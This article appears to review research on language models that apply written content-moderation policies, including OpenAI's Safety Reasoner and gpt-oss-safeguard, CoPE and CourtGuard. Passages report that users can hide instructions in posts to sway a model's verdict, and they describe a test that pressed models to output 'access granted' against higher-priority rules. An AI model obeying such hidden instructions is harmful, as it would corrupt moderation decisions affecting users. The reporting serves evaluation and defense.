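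*Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) offers some evidence from related tasks. Researchers gave models political personas. A small Llama model labelled more content as hateful with left-wing personas than with right-wing ones, whichever side the content attacked. Two larger models were more sensitive to attacks on the persona's own side. A policy prompt does not need a persona, but the results suggest that text around a rule can bias verdicts even when the rule stays the same.

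Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found in *Rejected Dialects* that reward models, which predict people's preferences and help to train language models, were on average 4% less accurate on African American Language than on White Mainstream English. They did not test moderation, so it is unknown how much of this bias reaches a model that labels posts under a policy.

Evidence on languages other than English is weaker still. In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) listed poorer performance outside English as one reason platforms do not yet widely use language models as independent moderators, but gave no figures.

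### Who answers for a verdict

When a platform wrongly removes a post, the fault may lie in the policy's wording, the model's interpretation of it, or both. Palla and colleagues pointed out that policy writers, prompt engineers and the model's supplier each control only part of the process, which makes it hard to hold any of them responsible.

Neumann and colleagues added that a platform's policy is only one layer of instructions. The model's developer may have set others that take priority, and the platform may be unable to see or change them. Users can also hide instructions in their posts to influence the verdict, a tactic known as prompt injection. A platform therefore has no guarantee that the model will follow even a strict rule.

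Gomez and colleagues compared arbitrary moderation to a judge deciding cases by flipping a coin. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty with 173 parties, requires restrictions on expression to have a basis in law. They argued that a random verdict violates that principle even if it is correct. They acknowledged that the treaty applies mainly to states, not companies. Their argument concerned trained classifiers, but it would also apply if a post's removal depended on a misplaced comma in a prompt.

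### Rules rewritten to suit the model

Palla and colleagues worried that platforms would come to prefer rules that models can apply easily over rules that fit their communities. Moderation could then become more uniform, much as American television did under the industry's code in the 1950s and 1960s. Neumann and colleagues saw a particular danger for communities with volunteer moderators. Volunteers who stop applying the rules lose the experience they need to revise them. Moderators may also keep their prompts secret to make evasion harder, which would prevent other members from seeing the text used to moderate them.

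These are predictions, and neither group measured such effects. The drafting advice from 2024 suggests that rules may become longer and harder to read instead of simpler. A platform could publish a short version for its users, but it would still use the long one to decide their cases.

In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, two models cited parts of a 177-rule policy to justify their verdicts on posts that Bluesky had already moderated. Forty percent of the rules were never cited by either model. Many of those rules may have been irrelevant to these posts, and a model's stated reason may not be what produced its verdict. A platform that deletes rules because models don't cite them could therefore remove one that protects a rare kind of speech.

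### Records, appeals and human review

To make verdicts easier to trace, Palla and colleagues proposed a "prompt genealogy", a record of every change to a prompt and the reason for it, along with logs of inputs and outputs. They worried that documenting every small edit would be a burden, but their own results show why even punctuation changes should be recorded. Software can save each version automatically, though testing each edit is harder.

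The record also has to identify the model. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found undocumented changes over time in how models handled the same topics. Models from the same company also differed greatly. GPT-4.1 refused to answer in 3.9% of cases and GPT-5 in 1.2%. The study measured refusals rather than labels under a policy, but a platform that relies on a supplier's model could face similar changes.

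An appeal is of little use if the platform runs the same prompt again. Palla and colleagues recommended testing a range of equivalent wordings before deployment. A platform could do the same on appeal and send the case to a person if the verdicts differ. This would catch verdicts that depend on the wording, but not mistakes that every wording produces.

Confidence scores are another way to choose cases for human review. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested two models, Jev and Laya, that can take written rules and return a label with a confidence score. Jev's scores helped identify likely errors in several tests, while Laya's were less useful. Jev's scores were not consistently calibrated, meaning that verdicts given 80% confidence were not reliably right 80% of the time. A platform may be able to use the scores to decide what people should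 check first, but not to estimate how many mistakes remain.

Jev also generally chose the correct rule more often when it received similar past decisions along with the policy. This partly answers the concern about lost community knowledge, because a forum could supply its own case history. But the forum's moderators would have to keep deciding new cases, or the history would go out of date.

Neumann and colleagues concluded that models should only assist human moderators, since a model cannot take responsibility for a decision. One reply is that people are inconsistent too. When two of the Bluesky researchers judged cases on which two models disagreed, their agreement about which decision was better was only 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Asirvatham and colleagues found that GPT-5 matched the human consensus at least as well as individual raters did on 20 of 23 measures of politeness,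 formality and political institutions. Some disagreement between models may therefore reflect questions on which reasonable people differ. But Gomez and colleagues also found conflicting verdicts on sentences about which every human annotator had agreed, so this does not explain all of it.

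## 2024 to 2026: OpenAI trains models to reason from a policy

Most of the models in those tests were not trained specifically to apply a policy. By October 2025 OpenAI was training models to do this, while still supplying the policy in the prompt. OpenAI described Safety Reasoner, an internal model of this kind, when it released two open-weight models that take the same approach.

### Safety Reasoner

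OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by reinforcement learning on labelling tasks, which changed the model rather than the policy that experts had revised in the 2023 loop. The model received a policy and an item to label, and was rewarded for matching the judgement of human experts. Suppose a policy lists property theft under K3, and the experts give that label to a request for advice on stealing a car. If the model's reasoning leads it to K3, the reward makes similar reasoning more likely. If it finds no violation, it gets no reward.

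OpenAI said this taught the model to reason about how a policy leads to a verdict. But rewarding correct labels does not guarantee that. If the policies used in training resembled one another, a model that had only learned OpenAI's usual rules would also match the experts most of the time. OpenAI did not say how varied the policies were.

OpenAI also trains its main reasoning models to reason about safety policies when deciding how to answer users, through a method called deliberative alignment. If a user asks how to pick a lock, a chat model trained this way decides whether to help using rules it learned during training. Safety Reasoner would receive the conversation and a written policy, and return a label. If OpenAI changed its rule on lockpicking, Safety Reasoner could apply the new text immediately, but the chat model would probably need more training.

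### Two-stage review

Reasoning is slow and expensive, so OpenAI does not run Safety Reasoner on everything. In domains such as biology and self-harm, small classifiers like those behind the Moderation endpoint first pick out relevant content, and Safety Reasoner reviews what they select. OpenAI wants these classifiers to have high recall, even if they also select a lot of harmless content.

Suppose a service handles a million messages, of which 1,000 violate its policy. The first stage catches 95% of the violations and wrongly selects 5% of the harmless messages. Safety Reasoner then reads about 50,900 messages, or roughly 5% of the total. If it recognises 90% of the 950 violations that reach it, the two stages together catch 855, or 85.5% of all violations, which is lower than either stage's own rate. Even a perfect second stage would miss the 50 violations that the first stage didn't select.

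The service could lower the first stage's threshold to catch 99% of violations, which would raise the combined rate to 89.1%. But if the first stage then selected 20% of harmless messages, Safety Reasoner would have to process about four times as many messages.

This arrangement also limits how quickly a policy change can take effect. Safety Reasoner can apply a new rule about biology at once if the first stage already selects everything related to biology. A rule on a subject that no classifier detects would have no effect until OpenAI trained a classifier for it or sent more content directly to Safety Reasoner.

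When OpenAI launches a new model, it often starts with stricter policies and uses a lot of compute to apply them, then adjusts the policies as it learns more about the risks. In some launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total compute. For image generation and the video model Sora 2, Safety Reasoner checks outputs step by step and can block them in real time. In other cases, it runs in the background while the user continues, and OpenAI intervenes if it finds something unsafe. This avoids a delay, but the user may see harmful content before OpenAI intervenes.

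### gpt-oss-safeguard

On 29 October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which have about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. Both are fine-tuned versions of its general-purpose gpt-oss models. Anyone can download, modify and deploy them under the Apache 2.0 licence. A platform that runs its own copy avoids the undocumented changes a supplier may make to a model it hosts.

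The models take a policy and a piece of text, which can be a single message or a whole chat, and return a verdict along with their chain of thought. Developers can choose low, medium or high reasoning effort. The policy doesn't have to be about safety. OpenAI suggested that a gaming forum could use the models to find posts about cheating, and a review site could use them to find reviews that appear fake.

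OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives three sets of scores. One is multi-policy accuracy on an internal test, where the model receives several policies at once and an item counts as correct only if the model's labels match the golden set under every policy. The other two are F1 scores on the public test set from 2022 and on ToxicChat, a public collection of users' queries to an open-source chatbot.

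| Model | Multi-policy accuracy | F1, 2022 set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The larger model can get most individual verdicts right and still score 46.3%, because an item counts as correct only if the model is right under every policy. If a model were right 90% of the time under each of seven policies, and its mistakes were independent, it would be right under all seven on 0.9⁷ ≈ 48% of items. Seven is hypothetical, since OpenAI did not say how many policies it used. Real mistakes are also unlikely to be independent. A post in coded language may confuse the model under several policies at once, which would make the joint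 score higher for the same accuracy per policy.

The strict measure also magnifies differences between models. Training raised the 120b model's score by 13.8 points over the gpt-oss model it started from. That would mean a rise from about 85% to 90% on each policy, again assuming seven independent policies. Training still made much more difference than size, since the 120b version beat the 20b by only 2.7 points.

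OpenAI was especially surprised that such small models beat gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. But the 20b model led by 0.4 points, and it's impossible to tell whether that was chance without the number of test items. The test also used OpenAI's policies and labels, so it doesn't show how well the models apply an unfamiliar platform's rules.

The gains were mostly smaller on the public test sets. Both gpt-oss-safeguard models scored about three points above gpt-5-thinking on the 2022 set but below it on ToxicChat. OpenAI reported no significant difference between them and Safety Reasoner on the 2022 set. These tests cover familiar kinds of harmful content, most of which a general model may recognise without close attention to the policy. For ToxicChat, OpenAI used a short prompt adapted from its internal policies, so some errors may come from differences between that prompt and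 the rules used to label the data. OpenAI still expected developers to prefer the gpt-oss-safeguard models for this kind of task because of their small size.

### Limits and written reasoning

OpenAI said that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can outperform the gpt-oss-safeguard models, and that training one may be worth the effort for more complex risks. It also warned that the gpt-oss-safeguard models can be too slow and expensive to run on all of a platform's content.

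OpenAI presented the chain of thought as a way for developers to see how the model reaches its decisions, but said it can contain invented content, including language that does not reflect the policy the model was asked to apply. The model could, for example, justify removing a post by citing a clause that does not exist. OpenAI did not train the written reasoning directly, partly because the company thought it critical to understand how the models reason. Training a model to produce reasoning that looks correct might only have hidden its mistakes.

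A platform could use software to check that every clause the model quotes appears in the policy. This would catch invented clauses, but not real ones that had nothing to do with the verdict. Masnick's doubt about GPT-4's explanations therefore applies here too, and a platform that must give users reasons for its decisions should not simply copy those reasons from the chain of thought.

OpenAI also tested the models for bias and in 14 languages, but as chatbots, a use it does not recommend. The bias test, BBQ, asks questions that a model might answer by relying on a stereotype. On its ambiguous questions, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b scored 93%, compared with 87% for gpt-oss-120b. These scores do not show whether the model wrongly flags posts in African American English or misses hatred of a particular group. The language test was a translated knowledge exam, on which gpt-oss-safeguard-120b scored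 85.3% in Spanish and 60.2% in Yoruba at high reasoning effort. Moderation may well be worse in Yoruba too, but OpenAI published no measurement of it.

The results on conflicting instructions are more worrying for moderation, because users can hide instructions in their posts. In one test, a user message tried to make the model write "access granted" when a higher-priority instruction forbade it unless a secret condition was met. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b passed 51.2% of the time, compared with 63.9% for gpt-oss-20b, and gpt-oss-safeguard-120b passed 72.8% of the time, compared with 78.0% for gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI did not know why the newer models did worse. These were chat tests as well, so they do not measure how often a hidden instruction would change a moderation verdict.

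### CoPE's contradictory examples

In December 2025 Willner and Chakrabarti's company, Zentropi, published its own model for applying written policies. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method designed to stop a model from relying on a general sense of what is harmful. The method trains the model on the same texts under contradictory policies. For example, a mildly insulting remark about a religious group might violate a policy against microaggressions but be acceptable under one that forbids only violent threats. Since the text appears with both labels, the model can predict the right one only by reading the policy.

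For each of seven subjects, including hate speech, self-harm and drug sales, the team wrote a moderately strict policy and four variants ranging from very permissive to very strict. For some subjects they also made smaller changes to each version, such as removing one protected group. This produced about 15 to 25 versions of a policy, each with its own labels for the same content.

The method depends on policies clear enough to have one correct answer. To find unclear passages, the team had Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, reword each policy while keeping its meaning. SafetyKit, a moderation tool powered by GPT-4, then labelled content under both versions. People reviewed only the items with different labels and revised the policy, repeating the process until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 above 0.9. Palla and colleagues had treated sensitivity to wording as a flaw in the method,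 but the team used it to find clauses that needed work. The process misses errors where GPT-4 gives an item the same wrong label under both wordings, because nobody reviews those items.

CoPE has 9 billion parameters and is based on Google's Gemma 2. It returns a 0 or a 1 with no explanation, and takes less than 200 milliseconds on a data-centre GPU. On the team's own test data, its F1 score was 91% for hate speech and 89% for sexual content, compared with 87% and 82% for GPT-4o. Both models scored 88% for self-harm. The largest gap was for harassment, where CoPE scored 73% and GPT-4o scored 30% because it found only 17% of the violations.

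Some of that advantage may come from the test. Chakrabarti and colleagues kept the test texts and policy versions out of training, but these came from the same process as the training data. On Ethos, a hate speech dataset from other researchers, CoPE and GPT-4o tied at 84%. The Ethos result is better evidence of how CoPE handles a new policy, and it is still a good result because GPT-4o is a much larger model. The tests covered only English, and the team had not systematically checked for bias against particular groups.

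Zentropi makes CoPE. OpenAI and SafetyKit gave the project in-kind support. The paper includes no scores for gpt-oss-safeguard, so it doesn't show which model is more accurate. A platform that needs fast verdicts on every post may prefer CoPE, but one that wants reviewers to be able to examine a stated reason would need a model like gpt-oss-safeguard.

### Tests by makers of rival systems

In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) at Virginia Tech and ADA University tested gpt-oss-safeguard-20b as a baseline for their own system. In that system, one copy of a model argues that a chatbot's response is dangerous and another defends it, both using passages retrieved from the policy. A third copy acts as judge, rating the response from 1 to 3 for breaking the rules and from 1 to 3 for practical danger. A total of 5 or more means "unsafe". With two rounds of debate, each verdict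 requires five model responses, and *CourtGuard* acknowledges the resulting delay.

Across eight datasets, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b had an average F1 of 78%. CourtGuard, running on gpt-oss-20b, scored 86%, and WildGuard, a trained classifier, scored 84%. With a simple judging prompt, gpt-oss-20b itself scored 81%, so OpenAI's extra training appeared to bring no benefit in this test.

The ToxicChat result suggests that the test design explains part of this. OpenAI had reported an F1 of 79.9% for the 20b model on that benchmark, but Suleymanov and colleagues found 32% on a sample of 270 items. They gave the model a policy based on the safety categories of MLCommons, an industry consortium, while OpenAI used a prompt based on its own policies. CourtGuard also judges chatbots' responses, whereas ToxicChat consists of users' queries. No system they tested scored above 58% on ToxicChat, which suggests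 a mismatch between the task and the labels.

Three people labelled another set, made up of responses to nine kinds of attack, according to the MLCommons policy, which gpt-oss-safeguard also received in its prompt. On this set, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored an F1 of 90.0%, compared with 90.4% for CourtGuard's best result and 67.4% for gpt-oss-20b with the simple prompt. As in OpenAI's 2022 comparison with Perspective, matching definitions probably helped.

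The team also replaced the safety policy with Wikipedia's rules on vandalism and tested the systems on 100 edits, half of them vandalism. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and CourtGuard got 90% right and gpt-oss-20b got 86%, a difference of four edits that could easily be due to chance. Still, the result supports OpenAI's claim that developers can use gpt-oss-safeguard for rules unrelated to safety.

*YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes another rival, an Alibaba model with 28 built-in risk categories that operators can extend or change in the prompt. Alibaba generated training examples in which the correct label depended on the added rules, an approach similar to CoPE's. To reduce delay, the model gives its verdict in the first token and writes an explanation only if asked, so the explanation does not affect the verdict.

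### Ready-made policies for teenagers

Someone still has to write a good policy for these models to use. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) explained that even experienced teams struggle to turn broad safety goals into precise rules. In March 2026 OpenAI released six policies on content that could harm teenagers, written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard and other reasoning models. They cover graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous challenges, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods. Common Sense Media, which reviews media for families, and the organisation everyone.ai advised on the policies' scope and on difficult cases.

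Developers can edit or translate the policies, and can use them to filter content as it appears or to analyse it later. OpenAI called them a starting point and said they did not include all of its internal policies. It gave no accuracy figures for them, so developers would need their own golden set to measure how well the policies work on their service. For instance, a rule on roleplay may suit a homework helper but remove too much from an app for teenage fiction writers.

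The release added policies but no new model. As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have released a successor to the October 2025 models.

### A classifier for one fixed task

OpenAI continues to train classifiers for particular tasks. On 16 November 2026, in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, it announced a tool for detecting images of child sexual abuse. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) helped OpenAI train and evaluate the tool on restricted data from past cases.

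A trained classifier probably suits this task better than a policy prompt. Platforms have little reason to set their own rules on material that is illegal almost everywhere, and past cases provide examples that experts have already verified. The gpt-oss-safeguard models also cannot read images.

OpenAI estimated from an evaluation on user-uploaded images that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings*, 2026). If the old tool flagged 100 images to find ten abusive ones, reviewers using the new one would have only 52 to check, and precision would rise from 10% to about 19%. The AI company fal, an early tester, said its reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material.

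OpenAI (2026) also published a model card, which describes how it built and tested the classifier. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) called the model card the first for a classifier of this kind. ROOST develops open-source safety tools and partnered with OpenAI on both this release and gpt-oss-safeguard. ROOST noted that the classifier performs less well on images of the youngest children and that OpenAI has not tested it on video. Organisations can use the classifier for free if they can review flagged images and report them to NCMEC.

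The model card also reports results by race. The main signal detected about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups, according to *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (2026) by Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, including Camille François of ROOST. They praised OpenAI for publishing the gap and called on it to investigate the cause. They could not say whether competing classifiers do any better, because the makers of those classifiers publish no comparable figures. OpenAI will probably have to retrain the classifier on different data to close the gap.
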